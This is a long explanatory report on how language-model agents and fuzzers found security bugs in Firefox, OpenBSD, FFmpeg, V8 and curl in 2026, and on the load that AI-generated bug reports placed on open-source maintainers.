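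Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that the other 90 or so were mostly crashes and logic errors without security implications. About 20 percent of the reports therefore described vulnerabilities, close to the 21 percent of OSS-Fuzz bugs with a security label, although the two projects use different criteria. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* adds that some of the less serious bugs were failed internal checks of the kind fuzzers usually find, while others were kinds of logic error that Mozilla's fuzzers had not found. Mozilla compared the situation to "the early days of fuzzing", when there was a large backlog of bugs that the new method could find.

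### A test case and a sanitizer decide

Mozilla had tried language models before, with much worse results. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments in static analysis, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read high-risk code and reported possible vulnerabilities. Static analysis has long been prone to false alarms, and the models raised too many for Mozilla to use them on a large scale.

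The newer agents also begin by reading code and forming a hypothesis about what might be wrong. But they then write a test that should trigger the error, run it, and revise the hypothesis if nothing happens. Ben Asher and colleagues call the tool that checks whether the test triggered the error a "task verifier", and for memory errors it is usually AddressSanitizer or a similar detector. Fuzzing had used the same kind of evidence for years. Glazunov and Brand thought producing a repeatable crash was a large part of why programmers adopted fuzzing much more widely than static analysis.

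After receiving Anthropic's reports, Mozilla built its own agent framework on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. The framework runs many agents at once on separate virtual machines, with each agent looking for bugs in one file. The surrounding system removes duplicates and tracks each bug until developers fix it, much as ClusterFuzz does for crashes. Because the model is replaceable, Mozilla could switch to a better one as soon as it became available.

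Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the Firefox bugs as real. Their statement that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations" is too strong as a general rule, because AddressSanitizer can establish that a memory error occurred during a test but not that the test used the program correctly. More than half of the crashes in Quartet-Fuzz's trial came from faulty harnesses.

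Firefox's sandbox keeps the part of the browser that displays a web page away from the rest of the computer. In Mozilla's tests of the sandbox, the model may alter Firefox's source code to look for ways through, but only code that runs inside the sandbox, because the test assumes an attacker has already taken control there. If the model changed code outside the sandbox, it could produce a failure that no attacker could cause.

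Relying on sanitizers also affects which bugs the agents find. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because such errors are easy to confirm, so their totals are weak evidence about mistakes such as the one in OpenSSL's signing command.

### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues published their assessment on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to it. The oldest bug they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone crash a machine they could connect to over the internet.

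TCP numbers each byte of data, and a receiver can report which ranges have arrived so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a report arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of the reported range was plausible but did not check the start, which was usually harmless.

The danger came from the way OpenBSD compared positions. TCP's numbers restart from zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two positions came first by taking the shorter way round. If a gap begins at 12 o'clock and the latest data received is at 1 o'clock, a report that starts at half past six is five and a half hours before the gap and also five and a half hours after the latest data. OpenBSD accepted both comparisons, so it deleted the only gap in its list, then tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed.

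Only a narrow range of starting positions satisfies both comparisons. If the gap and the latest data are 1,000 bytes apart, about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible positions work, or one in 4.3 million. A fuzzer would also have to keep a connection open with exactly one gap in the list, and a near miss would give it no more guidance than a random guess. Someone reading the code could notice the missing check and consider its consequences.

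The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of under 20,000 dollars, and it reported several dozen other problems. The run that found this bug cost less than 50 dollars, but the total is the fair figure because, as they point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### The FFmpeg line that ran five million times

The model also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. Each frame of H.264 video consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Each entry can hold a number up to 65,535, and the decoder used 65,535 to mark a position that belonged to no slice. But nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching that number. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the decoder mistook a position outside the picture for part of the last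 slice and wrote outside its allocated memory.

The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when a programmer reorganised the code in 2010, so it was present throughout Jurczyk and Coldwind's campaign. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so changing sample files would rarely produce tens of thousands. Coverage guidance would not help much either, because AFL puts every count above 127 in the same range and so gives a frame with 60,000 slices no more priority than one with 200. The division by zero in GitHub's invented web server is hard to find for a similar reason.

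Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be difficult to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by then.

Anthropic says it found thousands of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, and it chose these examples because they were interesting. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the bugs, so Anthropic could not publish the details and outsiders could not check the total. Anthropic paid security specialists to review 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent.

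### 271 vulnerabilities or three?

Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the release included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. But the security advisory for the release had 41 entries with CVE numbers, three of which credited Claude. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* compared the two documents and argued that the public record did not support Mozilla's claim.

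Mozilla explained two weeks after the announcement that it gives a separate CVE number to each bug that outsiders report but groups the bugs its own staff find. Three of the 41 entries were such groups, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total, 316, is more than 271 because the groups also include bugs that Mozilla found by other means. The three entries that credited Claude were for earlier reports from Anthropic and were not part of the 271.

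This resolves the apparent contradiction, but flyingpenguin was right that the 271 cannot be compared directly with the 22 vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6, because those each had a CVE number and the 271 did not. Severity ratings give a better comparison. Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity bugs, and Mythos Preview found 180, along with 80 moderate and 11 low. Even this does not measure the difference between the models, because Mozilla had built its own search system in the meantime.

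flyingpenguin also objected that the bugs credited to Claude were almost all memory errors in parts of Firefox that fuzzers had tested for a decade, while people had found the sandbox escapes. Mozilla then made a small sample of its reports public earlier than usual, and several of them were sandbox escapes. Mozilla says that such bugs are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing. The sample also includes a 20-year-old use-after-free and a tiny web page that overflowed a counter with a table of more than 65,535 rows, which fuzzers had missed for years.

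Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

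Language models in Mozilla's own system therefore account for roughly 345 of the 423. The last two rows add up to 78, which is about three times the monthly total in 2025. Some of the outside reporters probably used language models too, and the attention on Firefox may have led people to look harder with every method.

Mozilla gives a bug a high rating when AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous kind of memory error that ordinary browsing could trigger, even if no one has shown how to attack Firefox with it. Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker might find a way. Adobe treated the Flash crashes the same way in 2011. An attacker usually needs several bugs to get through all of Firefox's defences. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the bugs it had found, it succeeded in only two cases in several hundred attempts, in a test environment with no sandbox.

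Mozilla wrote in April that it had found no category of vulnerability that people could find but Mythos Preview could not, and had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that is right, the model adds a lot of skilled code reading rather than a new kind of discovery. That would still help a browser a lot, because few people can do such work and fuzzing covers the code unevenly.

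### 1,072 fixes in two versions of Chrome

Google reported a similar jump in July. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined (*Stronger with every update*, 2026).

The total includes bugs from every source, and Google does not say how many of them language models found. By early 2026, Chrome's security team had built an agent framework around Gemini, which found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. But by March, Chrome had also received more outside reports than in all of 2025. Models also drafted possible fixes for most of the vulnerabilities, so the total may have risen partly because bugs were fixed faster.

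Chrome's method differs from Mozilla's in that Google's agents use static analysis, examining the source code without running it. A second agent criticises their findings using notes from Chrome's developers about which inputs the code should trust. An automated system later tries to reproduce each report that includes an example. Google says its framework has a lower rate of false positives than its earlier work with models, but gives no figures.

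Google still fuzzes Chrome and considers fuzzing especially good at finding bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the browser or on combinations of seemingly unrelated operations. A fuzzer tries combinations that a person or a model reading one file might have no reason to try.

### Better models or more money?

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them.

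The number of vulnerabilities discovered also rose sharply, but spending may explain much of the increase. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly published high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. Anthropic had offered participants in its programme up to 100 million dollars' worth of use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent that much on running them, and the same problem affects comparisons of fuzzers.

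Epoch AI cites two pieces of evidence that earlier models were already good at this work. The first is AISLE's claim that even some small models could recognise several of the bugs Anthropic had presented as examples, but recognising a bug in the right piece of code is much easier than finding that piece in a whole operating system. The second is curl, whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

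Epoch AI suggests that the earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Those tools had still missed at least six vulnerabilities, which AISLE announced in September and the maintainers fixed.

In one comparison, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same number of attempts, one at each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories, and Mythos Preview produced 595. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding bugs, though it may have used more computing time per attempt, and the figures count crashes rather than vulnerabilities.

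Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in discovery was probably more in the quality of the reports. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better. It was also better at building working attacks, which help confirm that a suspected vulnerability is real before a person spends time on it.

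## A fuzzer and a language model compared on the same code, 2026

When Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real discovery, the team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably do at least as well. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared the agent with such a fuzzer, Fuzzilli, which he had created. Both looked for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, Big Sleep found slightly more, and each system found many that the other did not report.

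### One target, one bug tracker

Earlier comparisons, such as the short AFL run on SQLite, were lopsided. On V8, Google runs both the fuzzer and the language model as part of its normal work, and both look for bugs in newly added code.

Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously, and the first copies usually pick up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test for any bug it finds. Both systems report through ClusterFuzz, which sorts the crashes and files them in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß could therefore count both systems' results from the same records. He used April to September 2026 because Big Sleep's automatic runs on V8 began in April.

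V8 is a difficult target, with a mature system of tests and fuzzers. Fuzzilli is a specialized fuzzer, which Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) presented in *FUZZILLI* as a way to find vulnerabilities in just-in-time compilers.

### The winner depends on what counts

| Reports counted, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
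| Vulnerabilities with a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep filed more reports, but many of its early ones were about legitimate faults with little effect on security. These faults involved V8's configuration or its integration with other software. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly.

Fuzzilli is far ahead if only reports with a vulnerability label count. However, a fuzzer can trigger one bug in many ways, and ClusterFuzz does not always recognise the duplicates. It compares crashes by their stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed, and the same bug can produce slightly different traces. Groß describes a Fuzzilli report that ClusterFuzz filed on 11 May and closed later that day without any developer touching it. Most likely the developers had just fixed the same bug in response to another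 report, so the saved test no longer failed.

Groß therefore settled on a stricter definition, counting a vulnerability only if nobody had marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. That left 37 for Fuzzilli and 45 for Big Sleep, which he calls roughly a tie. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either system, a gap of eight or more would occur by chance more than 40 percent of the time.

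The strict count can still miss a real vulnerability if the developers have not fixed it yet, or if the fix mentions only another report of the same bug. The strict count excluded 79 percent of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and 53 percent of Big Sleep's, so comparing the two systems by their labelled reports would have exaggerated Fuzzilli's contribution.

Groß could not compare costs. Google had put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but not Big Sleep, and had tuned neither to find bugs as cheaply as possible. The two systems tied at whatever Google happened to spend on each, so the result does little to help another company divide its budget between them.

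The result also comes from only one program, one fuzzer and one agent. Fuzzilli is the product of years of work on JavaScript engines, and most software has no fuzzer so closely tailored to it. An agent might do better relative to a fuzzer on that software, but Groß leaves that to future research.

### Between 25 and 60 percent in common

Although the two systems tied in numbers, they mostly found different bugs, so Google would miss some by using only one. Groß found a 25 percent overlap in the specific bugs they reported. If this is the share of all distinct vulnerabilities, and each shared one appears in both totals, both systems reported about 16 of the 66, Fuzzilli alone reported 21, and Big Sleep alone reported 29.

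Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix some bugs before both systems have searched the code. If Fuzzilli reports a new bug at noon and a developer fixes it before Big Sleep's next daily run, the tracker will show that only Fuzzilli reported it, even if Big Sleep would have found it easily. Missed duplicates also lower the estimate, because two reports of one bug can be counted as two bugs.

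He therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both approaches could have found roughly 60 percent of them. That estimate could be too high, because a language model may have learned about older bugs from public reports in its training data, unless the experiments ruled this out.

Even with a 60 percent overlap, about two in five of the V8 vulnerabilities could be found by only one approach, and Groß recommends that software companies use both.

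### Distant interactions and wrong answers

Chrome's security team at Google thinks fuzzing is still stronger on distant interactions and odd combinations of operations. This fits how the two systems search V8. Big Sleep starts from the latest changes and needs some reason to suspect a bug, whereas Fuzzilli can find bugs without one.

Language models can also find some bugs that depend on distant code. Google uses them to check changes before they enter Chrome, partly because a small edit in one place can make previously safe code elsewhere dangerous. Google credits the agents Big Sleep and CodeMender with keeping more than 20 vulnerabilities out of production in May 2026.

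Models have a clearer advantage when a program gives a wrong result without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. A model can often infer those rules from the code or its documentation.

### AFuzz starts from old V8 bugs

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, give the most detailed public account of an agent searching V8. They ran their system, AFuzz, for about a month between February and April 2026. Despite its name, AFuzz does not generate inputs in bulk. It does variant analysis, as Big Sleep did in 2024. Four agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, work in turn:

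1. The first reads the report and the fix for an old bug and works out its cause.
2. The second looks for other places in V8 where the same cause might lead to a bug, and writes a hypothesis about each.
3. The third writes tests for a hypothesis and revises them if nothing goes wrong.
4. The fourth repeats any successful test and checks that it did not depend on a forbidden setting.

Similar old bugs lead to similar hypotheses, so AFuzz records the hypotheses it has tried. If a new hypothesis concerns code within 20 lines of the code in an earlier one, a cheaper model compares the two and rejects the new one if they are essentially the same. For much the same reason, a coverage-guided fuzzer discards inputs that reach no new code.

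Park and Yun collected 3,146 old V8 security bugs and had the resources to run AFuzz on about 750 of them. AFuzz found 40 bugs. By the time of the paper, V8's developers had fixed 28, confirmed two and classed three as duplicates, and seven were still under review. Four of the 40 bugs earned bounties totalling $35,000, and six could occur only with experimental features switched on.

Many of the 40 were logic bugs. The third agent accepts a crash or a failed internal check as evidence, but it also accepts a result that contradicts the JavaScript standard. For example, on two less common types of processor, one of V8's compilers rounded numbers with this shortcut:

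round(*x*) = ⌊*x* + 0.5⌋

The shortcut rounds to the nearest integer by adding 0.5 and rounding down, which works for 2.3 and 2.7. But it fails for the largest number below 0.5 that JavaScript can store, about 0.49999999999999994. The sum is so close to 1 that the computer stores exactly 1, so the shortcut returns 1 instead of 0, without crashing. AFuzz also reported this shortcut in JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine.

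AFuzz found that bug when Park and Yun used V8 bug reports to search other browsers' engines. Starting from 100 V8 bugs for each engine, it found 14 bugs in JavaScriptCore and five in Firefox's SpiderMonkey, one of them a duplicate. The engines share little code, so the agents had to look for the cause of an old bug in a different implementation.

### A variant of Big Sleep's own discovery

One of the V8 bugs, CVE-2026-2649, is closely related to a bug that Big Sleep found earlier. V8 has several compilers, which represent a script as a network of operations and record how many inputs each operation has. Big Sleep had found that one of these compilers, Maglev, stored this number in 16 bits, which can hold a maximum of 65,535. A script with enough variables could exceed that limit, and Maglev would then record a number that was far too small.

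AFuzz started from that report and found the same mistake in another compiler, Turboshaft. If an operation had 66,000 inputs, Turboshaft recorded only 464 (66,000 − 65,536), and later stages could then access memory out of bounds. Only the versions that developers use for testing included a check for this error.

The second bug involved a quite different kind of program, one that used WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, and very large tables of jump destinations. V8 limits a single table to 65,520 entries, just under what 16 bits can hold, but two tables that lead to the same place can together exceed the limit. A fuzzer that altered the JavaScript test for the Maglev bug would have been very unlikely to turn it into such a program. A static-analysis tool looking for similar code would probably also have missed the bug, because the two compilers store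 the number in different ways.

Park and Yun infer that Big Sleep had investigated this family of bugs in Maglev but had not found the Turboshaft variant. The inference seems reasonable, but Google has not published how thoroughly Big Sleep searched at the time, and the daily runs that Groß measured began only in April 2026.

Park and Yun's comparison with Fuzzilli is weaker. They ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours, and it found no bugs and reached about 18 percent of the code. Google had been running Fuzzilli on V8 for years, so it had probably already found most of the bugs a three-day run could find. Google's continuous runs still found 37 vulnerabilities in six months. V8's fuzzers had also found one of AFuzz's three duplicates a day before Park and Yun reported it. A V8 developer thanked them anyway, because the cause had not been clear from the fuzzers' results.

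### A thousand dollars of searching

Park and Yun also tested whether AFuzz needed four separate agents. They gave one agent the whole job, with much the same instructions, and compared the two designs at the model's highest effort setting:

| Design | Bugs found for about $1,000 | Bugs found from 100 old bugs | Cost of those 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents in turn | 3 | 9 | $2,846 |
| One agent | 8 | 8 | $1,189 |

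The single agent was much cheaper and found almost as many bugs from the same material. It often divided the work among its own helpers, so the fixed stages may have added little. Anthropic also found that the simplest methods worked best when it tested four ways of finding logic bugs with language models.

The old bugs seem to matter more than the number of stages. At the highest effort setting, the agents found one bug for about $1,000 without the old bugs and three with them. At the lowest setting, they found none without them and four with them. But each figure comes from a single run, and the counts are so small that luck could explain some of the differences.

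In these experiments, the single agent cost roughly $120 to $150 per bug. This figure does not fill the gap in Groß's comparison, because there is no published cost per bug for Fuzzilli on V8 and most of AFuzz's bugs were not known vulnerabilities.

### Two runs of one agent also differ

Fuzzilli and Big Sleep may have reported different bugs partly because each search involves chance. Checking how many of the same bugs two runs of each system find would help show how much of the difference is due to chance.

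AFuzz provides a rough answer. Park and Yun took the old bugs that had led to 21 discoveries in their experiments and ran the search from each of them five more times. The most reliable design found 15 of the 21 at least once. Over all five runs it made 32 of a possible 105 discoveries, so it found a given bug about 30 percent of the time. If every bug had that same chance in each run, the share of bugs found by both of two runs, out of those found by either, would be

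0.3² / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 18 percent.

The real figure is probably higher, because both runs would tend to find the easier bugs. Still, two runs of one agent might overlap no more than Fuzzilli and Big Sleep did in Google's records. The 25 percent overlap alone is therefore poor evidence that fuzzers and language models are suited to different bugs. Groß's experiments are better evidence because they were meant to estimate what each approach could find.

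Different language models may agree even less. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. The issues were not confirmed vulnerabilities, so some of the disagreement may concern reports that are wrong. Google runs models over Chrome's code several times to allow for randomness in what they find.

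### FuzzingBrain-Bench keeps the fuzzer out

Many practical systems combine fuzzing with a language model, which makes it hard to tell what the model contributes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* isolates that contribution by preventing the model from fuzzing the program it is scored on. Each of its 77 challenges contains a vulnerable version of a project's source code, a harness, and a sanitizer or similar detector. The model reads the code and writes inputs, then submits them one at a time to a tool that runs each through the harness three times. The model cannot open the compiled harness, because it could then fuzz the program, and its score might depend on how long it was allowed to do so. It also has no network access, so it cannot look up the published bug report.

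The model gets credit for any crash in the library, even if the crash comes from a bug other than the one the researchers had in mind, as long as it looks the same in all three runs. The benchmark identifies duplicates by comparing the error type and up to three function names from the stack trace. One bug reached by several routes can therefore count more than once, the same problem that inflated Fuzzilli's total of 178.

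Claude Opus 4.8 produced crashes in 60 of the 77 challenges. Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, produced crashes in four of the remaining 17, and no model did in the other 13. Sonnet's four successes again suggest that a single run by the best available model misses reachable bugs.

Opus looks much worse on the benchmark's main score, with 196 of 579 points. Sonnet scored 156 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 58. The score for each challenge is the number of crashes, up to three, multiplied by a difficulty from 1 to 5. The researchers set the difficulties from the results of these same three models, which they acknowledge is circular. The 13 challenges that no model crashed received the top difficulty and account for 13 × 3 × 5 = 195 points, so the scoring method put a third of the total out of the models' reach. Opus scored 51 percent of the remaining points.

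Every challenge involves a failure that a harness and a detector can expose, so the benchmark does not cover errors like the one in V8's rounding. Some of its bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, where fuzzers had found them first, but the published scores cover only language models. Running an ordinary fuzzer on the same 77 harnesses would show whether it could crash any of the 13 that all three models failed to crash.

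## From bug report to fix, and the load on maintainers

A benchmark can end once a bug causes a crash, but in a real project a maintainer (a person responsible for the software) still has to triage the report, which means deciding whether it is real, new and serious, and then fix the code and release a new version. Users are no safer until then. Linux developers were struggling to keep up with machine-generated reports years before language models could find bugs.

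### Fuzzers built up the first backlogs

In November 2018, about 440 of the Linux bugs that syzbot had reported were unfixed. By 2025, the backlog had grown to more than 1,500. The share of bugs that developers fixed had risen from 69 percent to about 80 percent, but syzbot kept finding more.

syzbot emails its reports before any person has looked at the bug, so a kernel developer often has to work out the cause from little more than a crash message and a test program. Developers of Linux file systems have been among those who complained. syzbot tests their code with disk images that it has deliberately damaged. The developers object that real disks rarely go wrong in such ways, and that opening a disk normally requires an administrator's rights. The usual reply is that many desktop computers open a USB stick as soon as somebody plugs it in, so a stranger can supply the damaged disk. Whoever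 is right about a given bug, somebody has to spend time finding out.

Google engineers fuzzed FFmpeg between 2011 and 2014, and one maintainer wrote two thirds of the fixes.

### FFmpeg's volunteers ask for patches

Google's agent Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format that LucasArts used in 1990s games such as *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's volunteer developers fixed it, but in late 2025 they complained on social media that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find bugs in their hobby code and leaving them to do the repairs. Google's own products depend on FFmpeg. The developers argued that if a bug was serious enough to publish after 90 days, Google should send a patch with the report or pay somebody to write one.

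Google's defenders answered that the format's age doesn't protect users. FFmpeg chooses a decoder based on the file, so an attacker can trigger the old decoder by supplying a file in that format. Keeping quiet about the bug would leave users exposed to anyone else who found it. Google also pays for a good deal of open-source security work, including OSS-Fuzz.

This is a good reason to report the bug, but it does not determine who should fix it. An agent that has found the cause of a bug and written a test that triggers it has already done much of the work of writing a patch. The volunteers therefore had the stronger argument about patches, and in 2026 Google began including patches with some of its reports.

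A change to Project Zero's disclosure policy had added to the tension. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly announced its vulnerability reports within about a week of sending them. It names the company or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the 90-day disclosure deadline, but gives no technical details. Google applied the same policy to Big Sleep.

The policy is meant to help companies that build other people's code into their products. These companies often take a long time to pick up a fix the original developers have already made, and with early notice they know to ask about it. But the same notice puts a small volunteer project under a public deadline.

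### Invented reports end curl's bug bounty

The best record of the load on maintainers comes from curl, a data-transfer tool. Its founder and leader, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures. He estimates that thirty billion copies of curl are in use, including in phones, cars and televisions.

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,200 each. By 2025 the money was also attracting people who asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability and passed on whatever it wrote. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) includes one such report, which attributed the problem to a function that did not exist and contained a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened.

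In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that curl was getting about two security reports a week. About 20 percent were AI-generated junk, and only about 5 percent described real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the security team's seven members each worked on a report for 30 minutes to three hours, so each report took 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At one real vulnerability per 20 reports, the team worked 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. Some members had only three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all of that time.

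curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The project also moved its reporting from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, but that turned out to be a mistake. Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

### From March 2026, most of the reports were sound

The invented reports almost disappeared, but the total number of reports went up. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the rate of reports in April at about double that of 2025, with 15 or 16 percent confirmed as vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became a problem.

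Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the people who sent junk, but better models probably mattered more, because the same thing was happening at other projects. When Stenberg asked maintainers on social media, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. The poll was informal, and people with the problem were more likely to answer.

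Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, 18 reports came in within 24 hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier. He was spending nearly all his working time on the reports, and for the first time his wife told him she was worried about his hours.

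Accurate bug reports take the curl team longer to handle than invented ones. The team can reject an invented report as soon as it sees that the function described does not exist. When a report describes something curl really does, the team has to decide whether that behavior could hurt anyone. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per issue, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

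Language models are poor at making this decision, though Stenberg adds that human reporters are too. Their reports often describe odd combinations of curl's many options that cause something unexpected but that no real application would use. Other reports describe behaviour that the documentation already explains.

Even a trivial bug can take up maintainers' time for months. curl had a bug in how it checked a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. The bug mattered only if the address began with a dot, as in `https://.example.com/`. Such a name cannot exist in the internet's directory of names, so someone would first have to set it up on the user's own computer. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but decided it did not deserve a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the maintainers for their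 reasons in February, May and June, received much the same answer each time, and then agreed with them (Stenberg).

None of this has turned curl's maintainers against AI tools. They had scanned their own code with several, and Stenberg credits the scans with 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year.

### A month off and a serious bug

In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to new features and documentation. They had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no company bought a support contract in response. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried.

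Some people have advised Stenberg to ignore AI-generated reports altogether. Had he done so, he could have missed the first vulnerability since October 2023 that the curl team rated as high severity. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it in September, using the company's new OSS Scanner service. It was a use-after-free in curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection. If a server broke off an upload at the wrong moment, curl freed the memory for that transfer but kept a pointer to it. A malicious server might have been able to run its own code on the user's computer, though Stenberg thinks that an attack would be very difficult and would most likely just crash the program.

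The team confirmed the bug within hours of receiving the report on 15 September. The fix came out on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and keeps only the more serious ones private. Over 90 percent of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help judge and fix the public ones, and accepts that attackers will also see them earlier. He would have preferred to dismiss the least serious vulnerabilities, but if curl refuses a CVE number for a real one, someone else can assign it.

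### Forty-five reports, five vulnerabilities

Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on OSS-Fuzz. The service scans open-source projects on its own machines and sends the results to their maintainers. curl enrolled in late October, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 other bugs. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers agreed that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

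| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 5% | Not given | About 20% AI-made junk |
| 2026, before November | 15–16% in April | About 43% | Hardly any invented |
| Anthropic's 45, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

If the April rate is typical of 2026, about 40 percent of that year's ordinary reports described neither a vulnerability nor a new bug. Many were presumably duplicates, since several people often run the same tools on the same code. Anthropic's scan had a much better rate, with 41 of its 45 findings pointing to something worth fixing. It did worse at recognising vulnerabilities, although curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

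By the time of that scan, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language such as Rust would have prevented only 14 of them. Most of the other 67 were not the kind of error that AddressSanitizer detects. A sanitizer could do much of the work of confirming memory errors in Firefox, but curl's maintainers have to judge most reports themselves.

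### Anthropic's 37,966 findings

The queue at curl is a small part of a larger backlog. By April 2026 developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the bugs Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic has since published running totals of all the bugs its models have found in open-source software. The figures below come from Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), later updates from Anthropic (2026), and an earlier total quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

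| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported vulnerabilities, up from 6 percent in May, but still only 1.7 percent of everything found. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. The real number of patches is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it and Anthropic has to look for the changes.

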